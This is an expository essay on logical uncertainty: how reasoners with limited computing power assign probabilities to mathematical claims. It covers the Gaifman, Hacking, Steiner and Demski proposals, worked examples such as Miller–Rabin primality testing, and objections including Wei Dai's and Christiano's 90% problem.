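Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that people's reasoning need not follow any such boundary. Someone can overlook a two-line proof from sentences they have been considering for days. Hacking's proposal avoids this objection because it lets each person set the boundary. Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that neither Hacking nor Gaifman says how a limited reasoner should make decisions. Pettigrew's use of Good's theorem partly fills that gap for Hacking.

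### Is this number prime?

Gaifman's paper applies these ideas to testing whether a number is prime. A coherent reasoner learns nothing from such a test, because it already gives the right answer probability 1. A limited reasoner can start by giving that answer a low probability and end up nearly certain of it.

Let N be a number near 10^100. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime. The *Miller–Rabin test* goes as follows:

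1. Reject N if it is even. Otherwise write N − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd.
2. Choose a random whole number a, called the base, from 1 to N − 1.
3. Find the remainder when N divides a^d. Square it and take the remainder again, s − 1 times in all.
4. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1. If neither happens, N is certainly composite.

At most a quarter of the bases let an odd composite number pass. Its chance of passing ten rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A prime always passes, so by Bayes' rule

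P(N is prime, given ten passes) ≥ (1/230) / (1/230 + 229/230 × 4⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9998

The remaining doubt is about 1 in 4,600, and passing ten more rounds reduces it to about 1 in 4.8 billion. The starting probability matters much less than the test. Even if it were 1 in 10,000, passing ten rounds would raise the probability to about 0.99.

The 4⁻¹⁰ is an ordinary chance because the reasoner picks the bases at random. The 1/230 is harder to justify, since it applies to a number drawn at random, but N is one specified number that either is or is not prime. Gaifman justifies it by the reasoner's limits. Suppose a machine draws a number X at random from those near 10^100. Before the reasoner sees the result, "X is prime" has probability 1/230. The machine then reveals that X is N. If the reasoner, with its limited means, can find nothing in N's digits that bears on whether N is prime, it has no reason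 to change the 1/230. Since X is N, "N is prime" must have the same probability. An unlimited reasoner cannot argue this way, because it can tell from the digits whether N is prime.

The justification lasts only until the reasoner finds something relevant. The number 10^100 + 1 is odd and not divisible by 3, which suggests a probability of about 1/77 that it is prime. But x + 1 always divides x²⁵ + 1, so taking x = 10⁴, 10,001 divides 10^100 + 1. A reasoner whose pool includes this argument has to give "10^100 + 1 is prime" a probability of 0.

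Treating numbers as random can also give badly wrong answers if the numbers have structure that the reasoner has missed. The LessWrong discussion mentions a probabilistic model of the whole numbers, by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which x³ + y³ = z³ has infinitely many solutions. A reasoner who relied on that model would be certain that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, even though the equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers.

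### Measuring incoherence instead

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane prefer to keep the usual set of possibilities and admit that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent. They measure how incoherent a person is by the amount a gambler can be sure of winning from that person, relative to the size of the bets.

*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) gives the example of a bookmaker who assigns a probability of 0.6 to both A and "not A". The bookmaker will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if A is false. A gambler who sells both tickets receives $1.20 and pays out $1, so the bookmaker is sure to lose 20 cents on total stakes of $2, a loss rate of 0.1.

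The result depends on how we measure the size of the bets. Suppose the bookmaker gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. A gambler who sells the bookmaker a $1 ticket on each outcome takes $1.50 and pays out $1, so the bookmaker loses 50 cents, a third of the money it put at risk. If we instead divide by the most that the gambler could lose on each ticket, the gambler does best by selling only the first two. This guarantees a profit of 30 cents, which is 3/7 of the combined possible losses of 40 and 30 cents. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares several kinds of measure and favours one based on Dutch books, along with a matching measure of distance to the nearest coherent assignment.

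For mathematical constants, Schervish and colleagues found that dividing by the bookmaker's possible loss gives every overestimate the maximum rate of 1, however small the error. Dividing by the stakes gives the distance between the estimate and the true value, so Seidenfeld and colleagues use this version for mathematics. Their example is the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2. Someone who gives each digit a probability of 1/10 has an average estimate of 4.5, which has a degree of incoherence of 2.5. The measure is a poor guide to how well a person has reasoned, because the person cannot calculate it without knowing the digit, and someone who was certain of 2 on a hunch would score a perfect 0.

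It does show how an incoherent person can learn by Bayes' rule. A square whose corners lie on a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area. Suppose someone knows that π begins 3.14159 but treats the square's share of the area as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. They sample random points in the circle, count how many land in the square and update by Bayes' rule. If the sample has 10¹⁶ points and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them land in the square, they become more than 99.9% sure that the next digit of π is 2. As the sample grows, their estimate almost surely converges to 2/π, and their degree of incoherence falls to 0. A short calculation would find the digit with far less work.

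### Finding a contradiction

Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.2, then discovers that A implies C. Hacking would not fault the earlier beliefs. Under Pettigrew's extension of his proposal, the reasoner drops the cases in which A is true and C is false, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. The probability of A falls to between 1/2 and 2/3, and that of C rises to between 2/3 and 1, depending on the original probabilities of the cases. If the reasoner had been certain that A was true and C was false, the remaining cases would all have probability zero, so the rule could not produce new probabilities.

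In Gaifman's framework, the discovery is a new proof of C from A. The old probabilities were coherent relative to the old means of deduction, but with the new proof, coherence requires P(C) to be at least P(A). The reasoner can lower P(A), raise P(C) or do both, and coherence does not favour any of these options. If the new proof shows that several axioms contradict one another, the reasoner can no longer be certain of them all.

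Seidenfeld and colleagues count the reasoner as incoherent all along. A gambler could have sold it a $1 bet on A for 90 cents and bought a $1 bet on C from it for 20 cents, guaranteeing a profit of 70 cents on stakes of $2, a rate of 0.35. The reasoner should try to reduce this rate, but it can keep betting before it has repaired everything. For example, suppose its probabilities for three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.9. It can still use the ordinary formula for the probability of the third outcome given that the second does not happen, which yields 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.29. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this answer does not make it any more incoherent.

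## Maximum entropy after a limited amount of proof

Hacking and Gaifman restrict which probabilities a limited reasoner may hold, but they still allow many different assignments. Charlie Steiner and Benja Fallenstein, later a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, each proposed that the reasoner choose one by proving as much as it has time for, then adopting the maximum-entropy distribution that fits what it has proved.

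Fallenstein used Gaifman's idea of a limited set of sentences and considered every way of labelling them true or false that no short proof rules out, even if a longer proof would. The post *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* presents essentially the same construction, found independently, in terms of coins. A fair coin decides whether each sentence is true, so every sentence starts at probability 1/2. For a chosen depth D, a sentence's probability is the chance that its coin came up "true", given that the results contain no contradiction of length D or less. A larger D represents more computing power. Every theorem reaches probability 1 at some finite D. Any sentence longer than D stays at 1/2, because no contradiction that short can involve it.

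There are 2^N ways to declare each of N sentences true or false, and we can call each way a *cell*. Each theorem rules out the cells that conflict with it. Entropy is highest when the remaining cells are equally probable, so in practice we can calculate probabilities by counting cells.

### Where to put the limit

In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, Steiner's argument for the rule borrows from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who based probability theory on a theorem by Richard Cox. Cox showed that any numerical scale of plausibility that meets a few consistency requirements must follow the usual laws of probability. The requirements apply to any statement that is true or false, so Steiner takes the laws to cover arithmetic as well as coins and dice.

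Deduction is then a special case of reasoning with probabilities. Let C be everything the robot already accepts:

1. "A implies B" becomes P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C), because A is never true without B.
2. The product rule holds for any A and B: P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given A and C).
3. Together these make P(B, given A and C) equal to 1, as long as A has a probability above 0.
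4. If A is certain, B is therefore certain too.

A robot that could repeat these steps without limit would give every theorem probability 1, so at least one step has to fail when time runs out. Steiner keeps the product rule, because breaking it would violate Cox's requirements, and restricts the translation in step 1. The robot can turn "A implies B" into an equation only if, for example, it has spent less than ten seconds on deduction or is within a million steps of the axioms. Steiner admits that these limits are ugly, because they have nothing to do with A or B.

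The product rule still holds under this restriction, because it relates three probabilities without fixing any of them. Suppose A implies B, but the robot has not proved this. It has four equally likely cells, with P(A) = 1/2 and P(A and B) = 1/4, so the product rule gives P(B given A) = 1/2. That is a poor guess about arithmetic, but it breaks no law of probability. When the robot proves the implication, the cell with A true and B false disappears and the other three get 1/3 each, so P(B given A) becomes 1.

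With only the laws that relate probabilities to one another, the robot would have some theorems at 1, some refuted sentences at 0 and no values for anything else. To assign the remaining values, Steiner also takes from Jaynes the principle that statements about which one has equivalent information should have the same probability. Maximum entropy extends this principle to everything the robot has left undecided.

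The robot reasons perfectly with "and", "or" and "not", but otherwise treats each sentence, even "1 + 1 = 2", as a string of symbols until it proves something about it. Suppose it considers A, B and a string X that means "A and B". It starts by giving all three probability 1/2. Once it proves what X means, only four of the eight cells survive. X is true in one of them, so its probability drops to 1/4. The order of such corrections doesn't affect the outcome, though a reader worried that it would. Each time, the robot recounts the cells that survive all the theorems it has proved so far, instead of adjusting its old probabilities.

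### The last digit of the trillionth prime

To guess the last digit of the trillionth prime, Steiner's robot considers ten sentences, from "the last digit is 0" to "the last digit is 9". At first it doesn't know how they are related, or even that only one can be true. It therefore treats all 2^10 = 1,024 cells (combinations of truth values) as equally likely. Each sentence is true in half of the cells, so each has probability 1/2. These probabilities add up to 5, which looks absurd, but the robot can produce them within milliseconds and start guessing.

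Suppose the robot first proves that at least one of the ten answers is true. This removes the single cell in which all ten are false, and the probability of each other cell rises from 1/1,024 to 1/1,023. Each digit is now correct in 512 of the 1,023 cells, so its probability rises only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. If the robot then proves that no two of the answers can both be true, only ten cells remain, and each digit has probability 1/10. If it also proves that such a large prime cannot end in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, the other four digits each have probability 1/4, the answer Steiner wanted. With enough time the robot would work out that the digit is 3.

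The robot can use these numbers to choose a guess. It only wants the cookie it gets for guessing right, so guessing 7 is worth P(the last digit is 7) cookies, just as calling heads is worth P(heads) cookies. It doesn't need to ask how good the world would be if the trillionth prime ended in 7, which may make no sense as a question.

One reader objected that primes make the method look better than it is. Mathematicians have proved that, in the long run, primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often, so treating the last digits as random will work well over many such questions, even though the robot never uses that theorem. In parts of mathematics where no similar theorem holds, treating the possible answers as equally likely may do much worse.

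### Adding one theorem at a time

Suppose exactly one of the sentences A, B and C is true, and the robot establishes this in four stages.

| Latest theorem | Cells left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
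| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first theorem removes only the cell in which all three sentences are false. A is true in four of the remaining seven cells, so its probability is 4/7. The second theorem removes the two cells in which A and B are both true, and A is true in two of the remaining five. The third removes the cell in which A and C are true and B is false, and A is true in one of the remaining four. The last removes the cell in which B and C are true and A is false.

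If A is the true answer, these theorems lower its probability from 1/2 to 1/3, with a dip to 1/4 on the way. Proving more theorems can therefore make the robot less confident in the true answer. This would not affect a bet if all three probabilities fell together, because only the comparison matters. But if time runs out after the third theorem, the robot will bet on B or C, each of which looks twice as likely as A. Its only evidence against A is that it happened to prove A's two exclusions first.

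The final theorem is about B and C only, yet it raises P(A) from 1/4 to 1/3. It does so because it removes only the cell where B and C are true and A is false. An earlier theorem had already removed the cell where all three are true. If the robot had started with the final theorem, it would have removed both cells at once and P(A) would have stayed at 1/2.

So the robot may have to update P(A) even when it proves something that isn't about A. It has to keep track of which sentences share a theorem with A, which sentences share a theorem with those, and so on. Sentences with no such connection to A don't affect P(A), because adding one splits every cell in two and leaves all the old probabilities unchanged.

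### Wei Dai's objection

In the discussion of Steiner's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what the method does with general statements. Let U be "for all x, Q(x)". Suppose the robot has proved that U implies n instances, such as Q(0) and Q(1), but has not proved or disproved any of them.

1. If U is true, all n instances are true, which leaves one cell.
2. If U is false, the n instances can still have any pattern of truth values, because the exception might be elsewhere. This leaves 2^n cells.
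3. U is therefore true in one of the 1 + 2^n surviving cells, and

P(U) = 1/(1 + 2^n)

A single implication lowers the probability of U from 1/2 to 1/3, and ten lower it to 1/1,025. Each instance the robot then proves removes half of the remaining cells in which U is false. After it has proved all ten, two cells remain and the probability of U is back at 1/2. The probability never rises above this starting value, however many instances the robot confirms.

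Another reader explained why. A confirmed instance is evidence for U only because U implies that instance, and discovering the implication was exactly as strong evidence against U. Discovering each implication halves the odds on U, and confirming the instance then doubles them.

The implications are also much easier to prove. "U implies Q(1,000)" takes one step of logic whatever Q is, but proving Q(1,000) may take a long calculation. Suppose a robot has derived 1,020 instances from Goldbach's conjecture and has checked 1,000 of them. It gives the conjecture a probability of 1/(1 + 2^20), or about one in a million. With more time, the number of derived but unchecked instances tends to grow, and the probability tends to 0, even if every instance has a proof.

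The robot doesn't learn to predict the next instance either. If it has checked every instance it has derived and then derives one more, it assigns the new instance probability 2/3, whether it has seen ten successes or ten million.

Steiner, who supplied the formula in reply to Wei Dai, conceded that one would expect a robot told that 3, 5 and 7 are prime to at least guess that all odd numbers are. But Steiner argued that the method was working as intended, because a general statement is true under only one way of labelling its instances and false under infinitely many, so someone with no other information should expect it to be false. Steiner attributed the discomfort with this result to people's habit of expecting simple things rather than maximum entropy, which is often correct.

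I find only half of this reply convincing.

It explains where the number comes from, but the number depends on treating every pattern of truth values as equally likely, and mathematical properties don't come from random labelling. A commenter pointed out that a fixed share of all possible formulas are trivially true for every x, such as those that multiply a long expression by 0 and set the result equal to 0. Steiner replied that the robot cannot examine the structure of its sentences to notice this, and agreed that it would be better if it could.

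The formula also assumes that the robot has proved nothing about the consequences of "not U". Each undecided consequence of "not U" makes it less probable and U more probable, so in Fallenstein's full construction the two effects compete. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* guesses, without proof, that the probability of a general statement with provable instances would tend to 1 as D grows. A commenter replied that if the probabilities converge and behave this way, the Sawin–Demski theorem applies, and some true Π2 sentences must get poor probabilities. The discussion left open whether the probabilities of undecidable sentences converge at all.

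### Letting the robot expect simple patterns

Steiner returned to the problem in *A basis for pattern matching in logical uncertainty*. In its example, someone tells the robot that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are "odd", a word it doesn't know, and asks whether 9 is "odd" too. The robot assigns this a probability of 50%, because each way of labelling the other numbers can be completed in one way that makes 9 "odd" and one way that doesn't.

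Steiner's remedy is to tell the robot how long the definition is. If a test of 14 characters decides whether a number is "odd", the labels must follow a fairly simple rule. A rule with a long list of exceptions would not fit in 14 characters, so "all numbers are 'odd'" becomes a serious candidate. Steiner then applies maximum entropy to the possible definitions instead of the patterns of labels, giving every valid definition of the right length the same weight. Simple rules get more probability this way because many of the 14-character definitions are roundabout ways of writing something shorter.

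In Steiner's story the robot now gives 9 a probability of 65.1%, and its questioner reveals that "odd" meant "prime". The joke shows that a preference for simple patterns will sometimes mislead. A reader of Steiner's first proposal had mentioned smooth structures, which are, roughly, the different ways of doing calculus on a space. Ordinary n-dimensional space has exactly one for every n except 4, and uncountably many for n = 4. A robot that extrapolated from the other dimensions would be confidently wrong about dimension 4. Steiner's original robot would not extrapolate without a theorem connecting the dimensions. The remedy is also hard to apply, because people don't choose definitions at random. Steiner noted that working out which ones they are likely to choose requires more probabilistic reasoning of the same kind.

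Steiner, writing as Manfred (2014), asked in *Thought experiments on simplicity in logical probability* whether the preference for simplicity is justified in mathematics. Suppose a trusted source says that a complicated sum equals one of three expressions, and one is much shorter than the others. It isn't obvious that the short one deserves a probability above 1/3. Scott Garrabrant replied that none of the priors he knew of makes simple sentences more likely to be true. Some push simple sentences towards 1/2, which looks like a preference for them when only one sentence on a list can be true. If exactly five of seven sentences were true, equal treatment would give each 5/7, and the same push would make the simple ones look less likely.

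### The number of cells and the infinite case

Each added sentence doubles the number of cells, so ten sentences give 1,024 and forty give about a trillion. Checking whether a given set of theorems rules out every cell means solving the same NP-complete problem that was an obstacle for the earlier proposal about primes, and counting the remaining cells is at least as hard. One reader thought that calculating exact probabilities was among the worst uses of the robot's ten seconds, since it only needs to know which digit is most likely. Steiner answered that knowing the most likely digit isn't enough when some outcomes are worth more than others, and that a numerical probability is a convenient way to combine many pieces of information.

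*Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson 2023) describes a partial remedy from philosophers who work on maximum entropy. The method draws a line between two basic sentences whenever they occur in the same premise, which gives a graph much like the web that Steiner's robot has to track. If every path from X to Z passes through Y, the maximum-entropy distribution makes X and Z independent once we know whether Y is true.

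In an example of Williamson's, simplified here, X has probability 0.9, "X or Y" has probability at least 0.95, and Y implies Z. A full table would need eight numbers, but these five are enough:

- P(X) = 0.9
- P(Y given X) = 1/3, and P(Y given not X) = 1/2
- P(Z given Y) = 1, and P(Z given not Y) = 1/2

They give Z a probability of 0.675. The 1/3 is another example of Wei Dai's effect, since Y loses probability by having an undecided consequence. A chain of forty sentences would need 79 numbers instead of a trillion. The ten digits can't be simplified this way, because the theorem that they are exhaustive connects all ten at once.

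For finitely many sentences, constraints of this kind allow at most one maximum-entropy distribution, so the robot's answer is unique. If two different distributions tied for the highest entropy, their average would also fit the constraints and have higher entropy than either. As long as the axioms are consistent, at least one cell always remains.

First-order logic can describe infinitely many objects, so there is no finite list of cells to count. Williamson instead measures the entropy of an assignment on the sentences about the first n named objects. One assignment ranks above another if its entropy is higher for all sufficiently large n. Some pairs of assignments may be impossible to rank. There may also be no best assignment, because every one that fits the premises ranks below another.

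Williamson reports that a unique maximiser exists whenever some assignment that fits the premises comes arbitrarily close, as n grows, to the highest entropy possible for each n. The premise "everything has property p, with probability 0.7" meets this condition, and its maximiser gives each named object a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 of having p. The condition fails for some premises that combine "there is" with "for all", and Williamson lists as an open question whether a maximiser can exist when it fails.

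With no premises, maximum entropy leads back to the prior from the raven example, which does not allow learning from experience. Under this prior, "everything has property p" has probability 0, and every sentence that names no particular object has probability 0 or 1. Williamson accepts this because he thinks statistics should handle learning from experience and supply the premises before the logic is applied. Someone who has seen a sample might add the premise that the next object has p with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Maximum entropy would then choose 0.7, the value closest to 1/2. This doesn't solve the hard part for a robot wondering about Goldbach's conjecture, which is finding a reason to put any particular number into the premises.

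Arithmetic also falls outside the largest class of premises for which Williamson reports a general method of calculating the answers. The method applies only if the premises give no positive probability to any sentence that has probability 0 at the neutral starting point. The axioms of arithmetic fail this condition because they include general statements, such as that no number comes immediately before 0, which have probability 0 at the neutral starting point but probability 1 once accepted.

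## Random theories built one sentence at a time: Demski's prior

Maximum entropy has trouble with arithmetic because its neutral starting point gives probability 0 to general statements, including some of the axioms. The prior that Abram Demski proposed in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) gives every consistent sentence a positive probability. Demski imagines a theory that grows by one random sentence at a time. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

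Demski's prior adapts Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence is roughly the chance that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits, so sequences with short programs get more probability. If we numbered all sentences and wrote 1 for each true one and 0 for each false one, we could use this prior to guess the missing digits, but it would ignore the logical relations between the sentences. Given that A is true and that A implies B, it would still leave some probability for B being false. Demski's construction avoids this by drawing whole sentences and throwing out any that contradict those already drawn.

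### Drawing a theory

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a random sentence from a fixed distribution that favours short ones.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything on the list. Otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2, and repeat forever.

For step 2, Demski uses a random grammar that builds a sentence piece by piece, choosing each connective, quantifier and symbol with a fixed probability. Each symbol has a number, which the grammar writes one digit at a time. At each step it picks each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11, so every extra digit makes a particular symbol 11 times rarer. The usual weighting by length has much the same effect.

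A tiny version of the prior has only four sentences to draw, all equally likely: U ("for all x, Q(x)"), its instance Q(0), and their negations. U implies Q(0).

| First sentence drawn | Still open | Both true | Only Q(0) true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Nothing | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| not U | Q(0) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Q(0) | U | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| not Q(0) | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

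U therefore has probability 3/8 and Q(0) has probability 5/8. Steiner's robot, which gives the three possible cells equal probability, would assign them 1/3 and 2/3. Demski's process gives more probability to the two outer cells, where U and Q(0) are both true or both false, because a single draw of U or "not Q(0)" settles both sentences.

### Why the probabilities are coherent

The process eventually settles every sentence. Suppose that each draw has a probability of at least g of producing A, and also of producing "not A". The list is always consistent, so at least one of the two is compatible with it. Each draw therefore has a chance of at least g of settling A, and the chance that A is still open after n draws is at most (1 − g)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0. If the list already implies A, "not A" can never get in, so A must. Demski uses this to verify the rules one by one:

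- A contradiction never gets onto the list, so its probability is 0.
- A theorem is compatible with every consistent list, so the process eventually draws and keeps it. Its probability is 1.
- If A implies B, a theory that contains A will eventually contain B too, so P(A) is at most P(B).
- "A or B" enters the theory exactly when at least one of A and B does, and "A and B" enters exactly when both do. It follows that P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

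The coherence rule P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) is a special case of the last line. We take A to be "φ and ψ" and B to be "φ and not ψ". A and B can't both be true, and "A or B" is equivalent to φ.

Any consistent sentence could be the first one drawn, so its probability is at least its chance of being drawn first. The prior therefore meets the strong Cournot condition, which Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther had to weaken.

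### What the prior learns from instances

Wei Dai's objection to maximum entropy was that a general statement loses probability as the reasoner derives more instances from it. Suppose we extend the tiny example to n instances, and again make all the sentences and their negations equally likely to be drawn. Then

P(U) = (1 − 2^−(n+1)) / (n + 1)

With ten instances, the probability of U is about 1/11, compared with 1/1,025 for Steiner's robot. If all ten instances turn out to be true, it rises to about 99.5%, while the robot's probability only gets back to 1/2. The difference comes from the runs that draw U early, which make all the instances true together. The runs in which U is false and all ten instances are true have a total probability of only 1/2,048.

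The full prior also includes rules with exceptions, which compete with U. "Q holds of everything except the number k" takes more symbols than U, so it is less likely to be drawn. How much less depends on how many symbols it takes to specify k. Some enormous numbers have short names, so an exception at 10^100 takes only a few more symbols to state than an exception at 57. Confirming Q for every number up to a million would rule out an exception at 57 but not one at 10^100.

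Demski concedes that the probability of a general statement need not approach 1, however many instances turn out to be true. A rule with a nameless exception, like the white raven in the earlier example, passes every check. One such rule is "Q holds of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, but not of everything", where the exception can be a non-standard number. The Gaifman condition would remove such rules, but by the Sawin–Demski theorem, no prior that satisfies the condition and includes arithmetic can be computably approximated.

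### Approximating the prior

No general method can tell whether a list of sentences is consistent, so Demski's approximation searches for contradictions under a time limit that rises as it goes along. To estimate P(A):

1. Set the time limit t to 1, and set a "yes" count and a "no" count to 1 each.
2. Start an empty list and add random sentences one at a time. After each addition, spend time t looking for a contradiction in the list, and remove the new sentence if one turns up.
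3. Stop when the list contains A or "not A". Add 1 to the "yes" count for A, or to the "no" count for "not A".
4. Raise t by 1 and go back to step 2.

The estimate is the "yes" count divided by the sum of the two counts.

Demski argues that the approximation converges to P(A) because every contradiction takes only a finite time to find. Nearly all runs settle A within some fixed number of draws, and nearly all of those draws come from some finite set of sentences. Such draws can form only finitely many lists, so some finite t is long enough to expose every contradiction in them. Once t is that large, nearly all new runs behave like the exact process, and their results eventually outweigh the earlier ones.

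Demski borrows an example of mistaken mathematical belief from Gaifman. Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, which a factorisation refuted in 1903. Let A be "if the basic axioms of arithmetic hold, then 2^67 − 1 is composite". A is a theorem, so its true probability is 1. Suppose the algorithm goes through 1,000 rounds before t is large enough to find the refutation of "not A", and that half of those rounds end in "yes". If every later round ends in "yes", the estimate is about 0.95 after 10,000 rounds and 0.995 after 100,000. During the first thousand rounds it stays near 1/2, and the later rise cannot be predicted from the counts.

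We can calculate how many draws are likely to be needed, but the search for contradictions is the obstacle because no time limit on it works in general. As Appel explains in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the exact version of the prior needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

Convergence alone doesn't constrain an algorithm's early answers, so we might also require it to give probability 1 by round n to every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*, such an algorithm could still give a theorem any probability until the deadline for its proof. For a claim about what a program outputs, the algorithm might not give a sensible probability until the program has finished running.

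*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what a requirement about the limit leaves out. If a question belongs to a class in which the answer has been "yes" 25% of the time, and there is no time to work it out, a probability near 0.25 seems right. If the questions are all decidable, each probability eventually goes to 0 or 1, so a requirement about the limit doesn't constrain the earlier estimate.

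Demski gives a reason to expect reasonable behaviour before the limit. If a proof is too long to find in the available time, the approximation treats the sentence like one that has no proof, so its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. A general statement with a very long proof would therefore still tend to gain probability as its instances turn out to be true. Demski adds that this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation. The expectation is plausible, but it concerns only one algorithm and the convergence theorem doesn't support it.

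### An analogy with Solomonoff prediction

Solomonoff prediction has a related problem. Its prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and different choices can lead to different predictions. Its defenders reply that the predictions almost surely converge as more data comes in. The prior is also uncomputable. The usual reply is that computers can approximate it, but this conflicts with the reply about convergence.

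A diagonal argument from Hilary Putnam shows why. Suppose a computer program gives probabilities for the next digit of any sequence of 0s and 1s. We build a sequence that always continues with the digit the program considers less likely, or with 0 in a tie. The sequence is computable because the program is. But the program gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n digits together at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole sequence 0. Every computable prior therefore gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Different approximations may do this to different sequences, and the convergence theorem needs priors that give probability 0 to the same things. Otherwise, two people who use different approximations may see the same data forever and still disagree, so a defender who chooses a usable prior loses the guarantee of agreement.

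This is only an analogy for Demski's prior, because Putnam's argument concerns a program with one fixed set of probabilities, while Demski's algorithm keeps revising its estimates. Two versions of the algorithm that use the same grammar but search for contradictions in a different order must converge to the same value for each sentence. The warning about stopping early still applies, though. If both versions are stopped after a year, they may give very different answers, and their shared limit doesn't help us decide which to believe. If two people use different grammars, their exact priors can differ as well.

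### Neither top-down nor bottom-up

The proposal is closer to top-down work, although it resembles bottom-up work in starting from an empty list, dealing with one sentence at a time and coming with an algorithm. The sentences on the list are random draws rather than things a reasoner has learned, and step 3 requires complete knowledge of what contradicts what. The finished assignment satisfies the coherence rules for every sentence in the language, and the proof takes only a few lines. Steiner associated this advantage with top-down work. The proposal also relies on a preference for short sentences, which Steiner questioned.

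Building a theory in steps is also not unique to Demski's prior, because the biased coin flips behind Gaifman's theorem do this for *any* coherent assignment P. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, the conditional probability of a sentence moves up and down as such a theory grows, but its expected next value always equals its present one, and it settles at 0 or 1. That procedure takes P as an input, whereas Demski's produces P from only a distribution over strings of symbols and a test for contradictions.

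The approximation is easier to classify because, with a fixed time limit, it is a limited reasoner that avoids only the contradictions it can find, much as in Gaifman's proposal. A later version in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* draws random programs instead of random sentences, and each program can contribute infinitely many axioms.

### The 90% problem

The computer scientist Paul Christiano raised an objection to the prior at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, wrote it up along with four properties that the participants wanted from a prior for a mathematician with a finite memory:

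- A computer can calculate it, and can quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom.
- As the pool of sentences grows, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences were added.
- Any sentence of length ℓ that coherence doesn't rule out has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ.
- If the mathematician learns that 90% of a long list of claims are true, each claim gets a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires otherwise.

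Demski's process adapts easily to a finite pool of sentences. It draws sentences according to their length weights, skips any that the earlier ones imply or contradict, and stops when none are left. A computer can calculate the resulting probabilities, but probably not quickly. Hahn judged that they have the second and third properties, and the objection concerns the fourth.

Let φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) be logically unrelated claims, each as likely to be drawn as its negation. The prior gives each claim probability 1/2. Suppose the mathematician then learns that exactly 90% of them are true. According to Hahn, the process still flips fair coins for about the first 2 × 10^99 claims it draws. About half of these come out false, which uses up all 10^99 of the permitted false claims, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must be true.

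If s is the chance that a particular claim is among the first fifth to be drawn, its probability is therefore about 1 − s/2. If the claims were drawn in a random order, s would be 1/5 and every claim would have probability 0.9. But the process tends to draw short claims first, so for a short claim like φ(7), s is nearly 1 and the probability is nearly 1/2.

The effect extends beyond a few tiny numbers. Under Demski's grammar, where each extra digit makes a claim 11 times rarer, the same calculation gives about 0.93 for claims with 100-digit numbers, about 0.6 for those with 99 digits and about 0.5 for almost all the rest. The average must still be 0.9 because exactly 90% of the claims are true.

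A number with many digits can also have a short description. Hahn multiplies a huge power of 7 by π, rounds down and keeps the last 100 digits to get an unremarkable number c. Written with this recipe, "φ(c)" is short, so its probability is also about 1/2. For a typical number of the same size with no short description, the probability is about 0.9. Hahn describes the prior as extremely confident that short claims are counterexamples to the trend, which is too strong for a probability of 1/2 on each claim, but the effect on groups of claims is large. If twenty short claims are independent, the chance that all are true is less than one in a million when each has probability 1/2, and about 12% when each has probability 0.9.

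### A dispute about conditioning

A reader of the note replied that the calculation was wrong. Before the mathematician learns the statistic, every pattern of true and false claims has the same probability, by symmetry. Bayesian conditioning removes the patterns that don't have exactly 90% true claims and leaves the rest equally likely. Each claim is true in 90% of the remaining patterns, so its probability is exactly 0.9, whatever its length.

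The reader illustrated this with three claims, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the information that exactly one of them is true. Before that information, each of the eight possible combinations of true and false has probability 1/8. Three of these combinations have exactly one true claim, so each claim has probability 1/3 given the information. The note's method would settle *a* with a fair coin after receiving the information, which gives *a* probability 1/2. The reader thought this confused the prior probability of *a* with its probability given the information.

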